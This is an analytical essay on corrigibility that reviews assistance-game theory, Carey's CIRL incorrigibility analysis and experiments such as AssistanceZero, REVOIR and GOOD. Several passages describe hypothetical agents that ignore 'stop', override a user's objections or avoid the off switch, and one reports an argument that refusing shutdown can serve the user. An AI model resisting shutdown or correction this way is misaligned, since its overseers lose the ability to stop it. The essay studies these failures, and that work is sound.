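The more things people might want, the stronger the argument for deference. Suppose a user types "stop" while an assistant is halfway through cleaning up a folder, and the assistant concludes that it guessed her wishes wrong. Four other ways of arranging the folder remain, all equally likely, and each is worthless to her if she wanted a different one. Another guess would achieve a quarter of the possible value on average. If she could achieve 60% by sorting the folder herself, the assistant does better to shut down and let her. With a hundred arrangements remaining, shutting down would be better even if she could achieve only a little over 1%.

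*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes the option this comparison leaves out. The assistant could ignore "stop", read her old messages until it knows which arrangement she wants, and then produce it. If doing so would achieve 95% of the possible value, it is better than shutting down.

Russell described agents that gradually grow more confident and stay cautious in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, which can happen while it is still far from certain. The agent can also foresee this point, and will defend itself now so that it can act later. The post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* measures how much an agent still expects to learn by how far it expects its beliefs to move over the next several steps. An agent can be very uncertain and still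 expect no movement, in which case, as Russell observed, its uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. The post cites a theorem under which the expected movement shrinks to zero fairly quickly. A researcher who measures only an assistant's uncertainty could therefore find a lot of uncertainty and no deference, even if the theory is right.

Designers can't make deference last by having the agent believe it can learn nothing from watching people, because it would then have no reason to obey "stop". If people's behaviour does give information about what they want, the agent can also get that information in other ways.

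Russell also argued in the exchange that staying switched on to observe is itself an action. He sees no problem with it if it is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might cause harm, as in his example of an AI that is blocking the train tracks, the agent can't be sure people will allow it, so the original argument for deferring also applies to staying on. He then considered an agent whose initial beliefs exclude people's true utility function but include one that is 0.1% different, meaning that people would still get at least 99.9% of the value. He thought this would probably be far better than what people could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

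Neither offered evidence about the size of the error. Russell's 0.1% measures the difference in outcomes, which is the quantity in dispute. A tiny error in the description of someone's preferences can greatly change what she gets.

Some defenders of the proposal answer Yudkowsky by separating the agent's reasoning from its initial beliefs. Suppose the agent gives some probability to what the user really wants. If it refuses to shut down, it expects to do better for her than she would do without it. The refusal then serves her unless the agent is mistaken, and more capable systems should make that kind of mistake less often. On this view, the real danger is bad initial beliefs, together with competitive pressure on developers to favour systems that get things done over systems with accurate beliefs.

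This diagnosis is fair, but it means that deference lacks most of what critics wanted from it. They hoped a system that accepts correction might protect people even when the procedure for learning their values was wrong. If deference lasts only when the procedure works, people still have to get the procedure right. Uncertainty could be useful as a stopgap while systems still have a lot to learn from people and the systems' uncertainty reflects that.

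Another reply is that an agent that has truly learned people's values doesn't need to defer to them when they give a mistaken order. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such an agent "aligned but not corrigible" (a corrigible system accepts correction) and finds this acceptable if the approach's other problems could be eliminated. In practice, though, an agent that had learned the wrong values and was just as sure of them would also refuse, so people couldn't tell from the refusal which agent they had.

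Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is new evidence, which bears on how final any "full" update can be. The request is a credible signal that carrying on could end very badly, so an agent that cares about people should change its beliefs when it hears one. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects the agent to resist anyway must assume that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically.

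In the two-outcome example, a robot that starts with a 0.95 probability that acting is good still favours acting after an ordinary refusal. But if people who shout "stop" are right 99% of the time, a shout lowers that probability to 0.16, and the robot stops. A robot that starts at 0.999 would still be at 0.91 after the shout. It would carry on if the bad outcome were worth −1, but stop if it were worth −100. High stakes and emphatic orders can therefore restore deference in a confident agent, unless it gives the user's real preference a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise.

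An agent that knows everything about a person's values can still have reason to listen to her, because she may know facts that it doesn't. *The Veto Variable* argues that agents gain by weakening human control, but it limits this argument to agents that treat both their goal and their own competence as settled. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes still gets some value from oversight. This is a reason to hope that some deference would survive, but that deference would no longer come from uncertainty about values.

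### When the model of the person is wrong

Much of the dispute therefore depends on misspecification, an error in the agent's model of people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes one such error in an assistance game (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for these games). The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely kinds of preferences the human has. But in 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code turns the −50 into +54.

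The faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants and treats her orders as evidence about it. But the risky action looks better to it than the safe one under both possibilities for what she wants, so nothing she says can change its choice. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and her preferences make the risky action a disaster, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey that either.

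A simple check inside Carey's robot would find real uncertainty about the human's preferences. To predict whether the robot defers, a researcher would also need to know whether deferring would be the better choice under any of the possibilities the robot considers.

Carey gives another example in which a check like Milli and colleagues' fails. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and stores both as the same action. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good one, and its predictions of her choices appear perfect. When it starts to act for itself, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever while its predictions still appear perfect.

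Something similar can happen in the folder without any bug. Suppose the assistant considers only whether the user wants old drafts deleted, and she has approved five deletions. If the odds started even and her answers are right 90% of the time, each approval multiplied the odds in favour of deleting by nine, so they are now 59,049 to 1. The assistant then reaches the drafts with client comments, which she wants to keep. Each refusal divides the odds by nine, so after three refusals they are still 81 to 1 in favour of deleting, and the assistant would override her. She would have to refuse five times to return the odds to even.

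Now suppose a second assistant also sees a 10% chance that comments matter to the user and that she wants drafts with comments kept. The five approvals involved drafts without comments, so they don't change that 10%. When this assistant reaches the commented drafts, its odds in favour of deletion are about 9 to 1, and one refusal brings them down to even. The two assistants have had the same experience with the same user, and differ only in whether they considered that she might want commented drafts kept.

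A commenter who advised on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes how this might feel to the user. If an AI is convinced that she loves vanilla ice cream, pleading for chocolate won't help, because the AI may decide she is biased against admitting her true tastes. Another comment on the essay argues that human error is mostly harmless if the agent knows exactly how people err, and that the damage comes from a wrong model of human choices or from initial beliefs that exclude what people value.

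The essay itself is more optimistic about how deference fails. In one example, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1, but doesn't know which is which. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. It learns that this action is bad, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for a round and then propose the other action. It disobeys the order to shut off without taking the action she objected to. Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, because a rational human would then say "shut off" only when nothing else was worth trying. The essay suggests that robots which fail in this way tend to pause or act cautiously, so the failure might not be catastrophic.

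That hope depends on the robot interpreting her refusal correctly. In the example it does, because its list of possibilities includes the truth and it knows that she is rational. Carey's faulty robot and the assistant with 59,049-to-1 odds instead go ahead with the action she objected to.

If a wrong model can remove the incentive to defer, deference could be built in another way. Carey considers a robot whose code forces it to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action at the start and shut the robot down if it takes the risky path, which gives her 0.9 on average instead of a loss. However, the faulty robot still has an incentive to avoid situations where she can give the command, and attempts to remove that incentive can easily fail. A large reward for shutting down makes even a robot without the fault shut itself down. Compensating the robot for whatever it would lose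 by shutting down works if avoiding the switch brings a slight loss, but fails if avoiding it brings a slight gain.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead puts safety and the task in separate reward functions and ranks safety first. The agent uses the task reward only to choose among options that the safety rewards already permit, so learning more about the user needn't make it less willing to stop.

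### Reading a decline in deference

Evidence that an assistant defers less as it learns what a user wants would support the theory, particularly if deference falls to a level that depends on how accurate the user is. A fixed rule of obedience predicts no decline, but trained imitation could produce one, so researchers would need to show that the decline depends on what the assistant has learned and not just on the length of the conversation. However, stronger evidence that uncertainty causes the deference would weaken the case for relying on that deference in a system that will go on learning.

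If instead the assistant has almost no doubt left about what the user wants and still yields as readily as it did at first, its deference probably has another cause. It might be following a rule, or it might think the user has information it lacks. This could be good for safety, even though it counts against the theory.

Declining deference is dangerous when the assistant's posterior over what its user wants is wrong. The decline looks just like healthy learning, because the assistant asks less, is usually right, and seems to know its user well. The error shows up only in a situation that depends on something the assistant never learned, and by then it may no longer defer to the user.

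### A test with one preference left out

An experiment could create that situation deliberately. The researcher teaches an assistant one user's filing preferences in stages: first that she wants exact duplicates deleted, then that she keeps signed contracts, then that she has no use for drafts more than a year old. The researcher never teaches the assistant that she also keeps any draft a client has commented on, and uses no files with client comments in the teaching stages. After each stage, the researcher measures how confident the assistant is that she would approve its next action, how often it asks, and whether it obeys "stop".

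Then the assistant reaches an old draft with client comments and starts to delete it. The user types "stop" and gives no reason. More old drafts follow, some with comments and some without, and she objects only to deleting those with comments.

| What the assistant does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stops, then asks about other commented drafts but goes on deleting the rest | It treats the correction as information, and its model has room for the missing preference |
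| Stops every time, but keeps trying to delete commented drafts | A fixed rule or a trained habit, since the corrections teach it nothing |
| Obeyed "stop" in the early stages, but now carries on or finds a way round it | Deference has fallen while the posterior is wrong |
| Stops, then asks about every file | It treats the correction as information but generalises too widely |

Identifying the dangerous pattern takes more than one "stop". Suppose the assistant knows that the user errs 10% of the time and is 95% sure that she wants a draft deleted. If mistakes do little harm, the theory recommends carrying on after one objection. After two independent objections, the assistant's probability that she wants the draft deleted should fall to 0.19. An assistant that carries on after five or six either can't represent her preference in its model or isn't learning from her at all.

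The experiment needs several comparisons. One group of assistants should learn about the client comments along with everything else, to show that assistants can do the task. Another should have equally long conversations that teach nothing about filing, in case assistants ask less as conversations go on. Some assistants should receive the unexplained "stop" after the first stage and others after the last, because the theory predicts less obedience later. Every assistant should be able to see the same facts as the user, including whether a backup exists, so that none stops because it lacks facts the user has.

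The choice of missing preference matters when the test uses a language model. Client comments are an obvious reason to keep a draft, so a model trained on millions of office emails might already account for them. The researcher could repeat the test with a preference that hardly anyone would guess, such as keeping every draft saved on a Friday. If the model adapts to corrections about comments but treats those about Fridays as mistakes, the researcher has found a gap in the range of preferences it accounts for.

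Even then, the researcher would have to infer the gap from the model's behaviour. It would be easier to start with an agent whose list of possible preferences is written in its code, such as an assistant built to learn from a player's corrections in Minecraft. The researcher could then delete one preference, change nothing else and compare the two versions.

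## Agents built with an explicit belief about the person's goal

AssistanceZero is an assistant that learns from a player's corrections in Minecraft. It helps the player build a house from a plan that only she can see, and as it works it outputs a probability for every type of block at every position. An experimenter can therefore see from these probabilities how unsure it is about her goal, instead of inferring this from its behaviour.

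Agents built with an explicit belief about the person's goal are the cleanest place to test the theory, but only for a limited purpose. Their designers programmed the link between uncertainty and behaviour, so finding it is not evidence about assistants without that design. These agents are useful as a known case for checking tests. A test that can't detect uncertainty-based deference in an agent built to show it is unlikely to detect it in a language model.

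### Helping to build an unknown house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of cubes. The building site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one. The goal is one of more than 10^400 possible building plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

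A neural network takes the history of the game and produces four outputs: which moves look promising, how many points are likely to follow, what the human will probably do next, and which block probably belongs at each position. The last output is the assistant's belief about the goal. The assistant then chooses a move by tree search, simulating many sequences of moves and comparing the results. The method comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero can score its simulated games exactly because it has the rules of chess, but AssistanceZero isn't given the plan, so it scores each simulated move by averaging over its belief about the goal.

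As in the earlier two-outcome example, placing a block that has probability p of being right is worth 2p − 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If only that block mattered, the assistant should place it only when it is more than 50% sure. But the search also simulates the human's next moves and how they would change the assistant's belief, so the assistant can wait to work on a wall it is unsure about until she has built more of it.

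Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated human based on 18 building sessions by five people. Their preferred human model imitates those people but also plans ahead. After three minutes, it had finished 26% of a house on its own, compared with 25% for real people. A model trained only to earn points had finished 79%. Assistants trained with such near-perfect builders did worst when paired with other simulated humans.

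That fits the theory, because what an action reveals depends on how the person is likely to act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the point that, in assistance games generally, the robot's new belief depends on the whole strategy it attributes to the human, not just on the move it saw.

The next table gives the results with the preferred simulated human, averaged over houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

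| Assistant | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next move | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They did not know which helper they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

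These results show that an agent can plan around an explicit belief about the person's goal in a fairly large task. They are weaker evidence against imitation, because the imitation assistant learned to help from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, after some preliminary training on simulated builders. AssistanceZero had about eight million time steps of practice as a helper. An imitation assistant with more training data might have done much better.

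### Learning from one broken block

In one game that Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate, the assistant builds the walls too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then breaks the rest. Participants in the study also noticed this behavior and were impressed by it.

The design suggests that breaking the block raises the assistant's estimate of the probability that the plan has air at that position. Houses usually have walls of even height, so the estimate also rises for the rest of the row. If the probability of air at a neighbouring position rises from 20% to 80%, the expected value of breaking the block there rises from −0.6 to +0.6. The assistant can work this out for the whole row without further instruction.

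This resembles one of the signatures described earlier, where an answer to one question changes similar decisions later. An assistant that followed a fixed rule of obedience would leave the broken block alone but have no reason to touch its neighbours. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report observing this behaviour but don't count how often it happened. They also don't report the goal probabilities before and after a correction, although the network produces them at every step. Those probabilities would help to rule out another explanation, which is that the network could in principle have learned to extend whatever the human starts.

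### Holding back for other reasons

Two of the comparison systems are warnings for anyone who wants to infer uncertainty from restraint.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out moves and those followed by reward become more likely. It built 0% of the house. The reward was noisy because the assistant's score depended on the human's moves as well as its own, and even a sensible guess about the plan often lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing, which an observer might mistake for caution.

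Several changes helped a little. The best version built 7.2%, partly because it earned points only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, since an assistant that earns nothing from the human's work may gain by preventing it.

They also trained the same agent to predict the plan, which gave it a readable belief much like AssistanceZero's. The share of the house it built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. So a network can hold a belief about the goal without making good use of it when it acts. Finding such a belief inside a language model is therefore not enough to support the theory, which also requires the model to act on that belief.

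The assistant that predicts the human's next move, much as autocomplete does for code, is harder to distinguish from a helper that is uncertain about the human's goal. It learned from 10,000 simulated Minecraft games in which a human model built houses, with the plans removed from the data. It acts when it is confident about what the human will do next and otherwise holds back, so its behaviour does depend on uncertainty about the human's actions.

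The restraint comes from how the program picks its moves. It raises each predicted probability to the power 1/0.3, which greatly favours the most likely move, regardless of whether a block would help her. Suppose the prediction is 40% for standing still and 2% for each of 30 possible placements. If the assistant sampled directly from these probabilities, it would place a block 60% of the time. With the adjustment, it would place one about 0.14% of the time.

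A test to separate the two would need situations where either the human's next move or her goal is clear, but not both. Suppose a house clearly needs two identical side walls, but it is unclear which one she will build first. The predictive assistant can't reliably predict her next move, so it should wait. AssistanceZero assigns high probability to both walls being part of the house, so it should start on one. If her next move is obvious but the shape of the house isn't, the predictive assistant should act and AssistanceZero should be more careful. No one has reported this comparison.

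### Asking when the answer is worth the trouble

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an agent that, unlike AssistanceZero, can ask questions. It runs on an existing language model and needs no training. The model writes up to five interpretations of a request, scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and turns the scores into weights. It then drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates the answer that a user with each interpretation would give, updates the weights and estimates how good its response would then be. REVOIR asks the best question if the question's expected value, minus the effort of reading and answering it, is higher than the value of responding immediately.

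One of their examples is the question of who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance the user means the 1947 original and a 40% chance they mean the 1994 remake. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and asking the user a question first subtracts c. Answering immediately about the original has an expected value of 0.6, while asking first has a value of 1 − c, so the agent should ask if c is less than 0.4.

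If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering straight away is worth 1 − 0.4c, because she has to correct it only 40% of the time. Whenever c is positive, this is better than asking, even though the agent is as uncertain as before.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on a set of ambiguous questions. REIGN, a variant of their agent, asks the question that most reduces its uncertainty, after allowing for a penalty on length. Entropy thresholding, another system in the comparison, uses the same kind of belief but keeps asking until the weights are concentrated enough. ReAct is a common prompting method with no explicit belief, in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and REIGN penalized messages beyond a limit of 300 words for the agent and 150 for the user.

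| System | Questions when the answer is final | Score | Questions when the user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.18 | 0.550 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 0.569 |
| REIGN | 8.18 | 0.529 | 7.77 | 1.48 | 0.556 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

The scores, which run from 0 to 1, hardly differ, but REVOIR asked less than half as many questions when corrections became available. Its total of questions and corrections also fell, except at the tightest word limit, where it rose slightly from 1.94 to 2.24. Agents using rules based on uncertainty alone kept asking. As in the off-switch game, uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when an agent should ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule like REVOIR's that also accounts for how much is at stake.

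Acting first and waiting for complaints is fine for film trivia, but it would be an unsafe way to decide whether to delete forty drafts. The rule can handle such cases if the designer includes the harm of a wrong action in the cost function, which in this experiment counted only words.

The second test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which the agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With profiles of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of an unfamiliar user's preferences and asked 2.0 questions on average. An agent that always asked satisfied 51% with 22.4 questions, and one fine-tuned to ask satisfied 43% with 9.5. An agent that never asked satisfied 29%.

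Much of this advantage came from how REVOIR represented preferences. The version above gives each preference its own probability. Another version tracks six complete sets of preferences and uses the same rule for deciding whether to ask. Without example profiles, the six-set version satisfied 33% of an unfamiliar user's preferences, about the same as the plain language model's 34%, while the version with separate probabilities satisfied 50%. All three asked roughly two questions. Six sets will rarely include one that matches all of the user's preferences, and a good rule for deciding whether to ask can't make up for that.

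Language models played the users in both tests. For the film-type questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini received the true meaning of each question, answered the agent and decided whether to accept its response. Nine people checked a sample of 89 decisions and agreed with 72 of them, but with only 8 of the 18 rejections. Real users may therefore accept more mistakes, and an agent that relies on users to correct it would then ask too few questions.

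### Tracking goals in conversation

REVOIR's list of interpretations lasts for one request, but in many conversations people work out what they want as they go. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called GOOD, designed for such conversations. Someone shopping for a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on vanilla for twelve people, then add that it must contain no dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new lists of goals and removes those that no longer fit.

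In the more explicit version of GOOD, the model then compares pairs of lists and picks the one that better matches what the user wants. A win adds two to a list's win score, and a loss adds two to its loss score. A tie adds one to both lists' win scores if they seem equally likely, or to both loss scores if they seem equally unlikely. The program treats a list as certain if its estimated win rate is at least 85% and the variance of that estimate is at most 0.02. The estimate is (win score + 1) / (win score + loss score + 2), so a list needs three outright wins if it has no losses and eight if it has one outright loss.

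The prompt then tells the model to act on the lists that are certain and allows it to talk to the user about the others. The link between uncertainty and asking is therefore a plain-English instruction, and if GOOD asks about an uncertain goal, that shows the model can follow it.

Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with the same kind of agent given either the full conversation or a summary of it. The tasks involved grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. GPT-4o-mini played the users from written profiles, such as a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake, with instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly. At least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the comparison agents in all three domains, at a somewhat higher cost per round.

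Language models also did most of the grading. When people graded a sample of the robot's actions, GOOD's explicit version scored 63% and the full-conversation agent scored 44%. The model grader gave them 76% and 29%, more than doubling the gap. People still preferred GOOD, so the improvement is probably real, but the automated scores are a poor measure of its size.

Ma and colleagues tested the belief itself in a smaller experiment. They took 30 multiple-choice questions, rewrote each question's five answers in four ways, and had GOOD rank the 20 results as if they were goals. GOOD put a version of the correct answer first every time, while a model asked directly for the most likely one was right about 60% of the time. When a model instead generated the candidates from the question, with no guarantee that the correct answer was among them, GOOD's accuracy fell to 33%, no better than the methods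 without an explicit belief.

The missing-preference problem also arises in GOOD, which writes its own list of candidate goals. Pairwise comparison measures only whether one candidate is better than another, so a wrong goal can reach the threshold for certainty if the other candidates are worse. The experimenter can read GOOD's belief in ordinary English but can't tell from it that the right goal is missing.

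### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments includes an off switch. In AssistanceZero, the human can break a block but can't stop the assistant. ADAPT's simulated user answers questions but never objects unprompted. GOOD's user can interject, but Ma and colleagues don't test an order to stop. REVOIR receives corrections, but the published figures don't show how often it repeated a rejected answer or whether that depended on its confidence. These experiments measure querying and learning from corrections, but not whether an agent yields when it is almost sure that the person is wrong.

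A first test could use AssistanceZero's existing outputs. Whenever the human breaks a block that the assistant placed, a researcher could record how sure the assistant was that the block belonged there, then see whether the assistant puts it back. If the human's removals are right 90% of the time, like the user's decisions in the two-outcome example, the assistant should leave the gap when it was 80% sure of the block and rebuild when it was 95% sure. An assistant following a fixed rule of obedience would leave the gap in both cases. Training assistants with simulated humans who make more or fewer mistakes would show whether the confidence at which the assistant starts rebuilding changes with the human's accuracy, as the theory requires.

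The researcher could also make a block disappear without anyone breaking it. The network's input includes which player last changed each position, so it could in principle distinguish an accident from an objection. An accident, like a random shutdown signal, gives no information about the plan, so the assistant should repair the damage.

To show that uncertainty causes the behaviour, the researcher would have to change the uncertainty while keeping the building site the same. The program could do this by flattening the goal probabilities before the search uses them. If uncertainty is the cause, the assistant should then place fewer blocks and put back fewer that the human has removed.

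However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that AssistanceZero performed just as well with the search switched off. In a run with a different simulated human, it built 27.3% of the house without the search and 27.0% with it. Without the search, the assistant chooses moves using its output for promising moves, which was trained to copy the search, and the goal probabilities play no direct part. That output may draw on the same internal information about the plan, or it may have learned responses that usually give the same result. Language models pose the same problem, and comparing how the assistant responds to corrections with and without the search would be a way to study it on a small scale.

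Testing shutdown itself would take more work, because a researcher would have to add a stop command, give the simulated human realistic reasons to use it, and retrain the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code and models, so other groups could try this.

With REVOIR, a researcher could keep the conversation fixed, set the weight of the highest-weighted interpretation by hand to 40% in one run and 95% in another, and deliver the same correction in both. The agent would need an explicit option to keep its answer after a correction. REVOIR currently estimates its chance of being corrected as 1 minus the weight of its highest-weighted interpretation. When that weight is 95%, this estimate is 5%, even if the right interpretation is missing from its list.

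The weights also need checking before anyone treats them as probabilities. They start as scores that a language model writes. If one interpretation scores 10, the other four score a neutral 5, and the program divides each score by the total, the top interpretation gets only 33%, however decisive the user's last message was.

The Ask2Decide benchmark, described in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), can test whether an agent asks questions because the answers could improve its plan. The agent plans a task for an operator who knows facts that are missing from the records, and a solver calculates how much worse the plan could be if each fact stays hidden. The benchmark also includes control facts that the agent doesn't know but that wouldn't change the best plan. An agent that asks about whatever it doesn't know should ask about both kinds of fact, while one that weighs the value of an answer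 should skip the controls. The benchmark would test uncertainty about values if the operator's hidden facts were replaced with hidden preferences, and it would also test deference if the operator could veto the finished plan.

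## Experiments on whether assistants ask when they are unsure

Researchers can read AssistanceZero's probabilities directly from its output. GPT-5 and other general assistants have no such readout, so researchers must estimate how unsure these assistants are before testing whether they ask because they are unsure. Several groups have made such estimates and compared them with how often the model asks. Most of this work concerns uncertainty about what a description refers to or which of several questions a user means, and very little concerns uncertainty about what the user values.

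### Estimating doubt from outside

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to give it the same prompt several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. If four answers out of five agree, the researcher records a confidence of 80%. This works with any model, but it is crude, since a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

A model also computes a probability for each possible next word, and some companies let outsiders see these probabilities. When the answer is a single word or number, its probability can serve as a measure of the model's confidence.

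Alternatively, the researcher can open a separate conversation and ask the model to give a probability to each possible answer. This produces an elicited belief. It needs no special access, but the model is simply writing another answer, and nothing guarantees that the same numbers influenced what it did. (Researchers can also look for signs of confidence inside the network, which is a different kind of experiment.)

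When there are many possible answers, researchers usually summarise their probabilities as entropy, −Σ p ln p, measured in nats. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, 0.69 when two are equally likely, and 3.18 when 24 are.

Expected calibration error is one of two further numbers that describe how good a measure of confidence is. It groups guesses by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an assistant guesses, for each of ten drafts, whether the user wants it deleted. It is 90% confident about five of them and gets four right, and it is 60% confident about the other five and gets two right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.15.

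AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The assistant gave six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

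An assistant can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If the assistant had been 60% confident about all ten drafts, its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence would not help it decide which drafts to ask about. If it had been 99% confident about the six it got right and 98% confident about the four it got wrong, its calibration error would be about 0.39, but its AUROC would be a perfect 1.

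Poor calibration or a poor AUROC wouldn't refute the theory of uncertainty-based deference, because an assistant could still ask out of doubt even if its doubts were badly calibrated. These measures matter more for safety, since an assistant that is sure of its mistakes won't ask about them.

### Describing a coloured grid

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, used a game in which a speaker describes one of three grids, each with nine coloured squares, and a listener has to pick it out. The other two grids' colours are very different from the target's in the easiest rounds and similar in the hardest. The descriptions came from recorded games between people, in which the listeners picked the right grid 92% of the time.

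The models played the listener. Ali and colleagues first required them to answer, and sampled each answer five times to estimate confidence. They then used a new prompt that required the models to ask a question if they were uncertain. A model that asks under this prompt is partly following instructions, but it still has to work out when the instruction applies. The table covers about 480 rounds.

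| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Average confidence | Rounds where it asked, given the option | Accuracy on those rounds when it had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | 0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% |

GPT-5-mini behaved roughly as the theory predicts. It asked in 6% of the easy rounds and 17% of the harder ones. When it had to answer, it was less accurate on the rounds where it later asked than it was overall. Yet its average confidence in those rounds was 96%. Either it asked when it was almost certain, or five samples were too few to reveal most of its uncertainty. Ali and colleagues couldn't use answer probabilities to check which, because they had them only for the larger Qwen model.

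Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked questions in about a quarter of rounds regardless of difficulty, slightly more often in the easiest rounds than in the hardest. Only 42% of its 116 questions were relevant to the task. Many of the others were like "which grid do you mean?", which doesn't tell the speaker what was unclear. One of the researchers answered every question, giving a clearer description when the question was useless. The model's accuracy on those rounds then fell slightly, from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose from 87% to 90%.

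This looks like a model that asks because the prompt mentioned asking. But its confidence, measured by its answer probabilities, averaged 77% in rounds where it asked and 84% overall, so it did tend to ask slightly more when it was less confident. Its accuracy was 76% in both cases, which suggests that its confidence had almost nothing to do with its mistakes. A weak form of uncertainty-based asking could produce these results, but it would not be useful.

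The smaller Qwen model got almost half the rounds wrong and never asked. All three models are now old. Alibaba has replaced the Qwen2.5 series, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5-mini.

### A puzzle with 24 pieces

In the grid game, the researchers could change the difficulty only by choosing different rounds. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) changed the instruction and the surroundings separately. In its puzzle, a human Helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces. An AI Worker sees 24 pieces but not the pattern, so the Helper has to describe each piece. Poelitz et al. replayed single turns from recorded games with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

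They began by comparing measures of confidence on 554 placements by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct.

| Measure | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the piece number | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same, rescaled to fit past accuracy | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Elicited belief over all 24 pieces | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The elicited belief removed the overconfidence but was hardly better at separating right placements from wrong ones, and the differences in AUROC are not statistically significant. Poelitz and colleagues used the elicited belief from then on, partly because they couldn't obtain word probabilities for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

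Next they rewrote the Helper's instructions at several levels of detail. The most detailed version gave the piece's number, colour, pattern and position, and the vaguest was "Place the next piece." From the most detailed version to the vaguest, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy of the elicited belief rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. Entropy should rise as instructions get vaguer, but 1.29 nats is oddly high for an instruction that named the piece by number and that the models followed correctly every time. A belief that gives one piece about 76% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 23 has that entropy. The elicited numbers therefore seem to include a good deal of doubt that the models don't act on, which makes changes in entropy more trustworthy than its level.

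As the instructions became vaguer, the models also placed pieces less often. The share of turns with a placement fell by about 24 percentage points per step in vagueness for GPT-5, 23 for GPT-5.5 and 9 for GPT-4.1. This fits the theory, but the wording of the instructions also changed, so the drop could come from trained imitation, since people often reply to "Place the next piece" with "Which one?"

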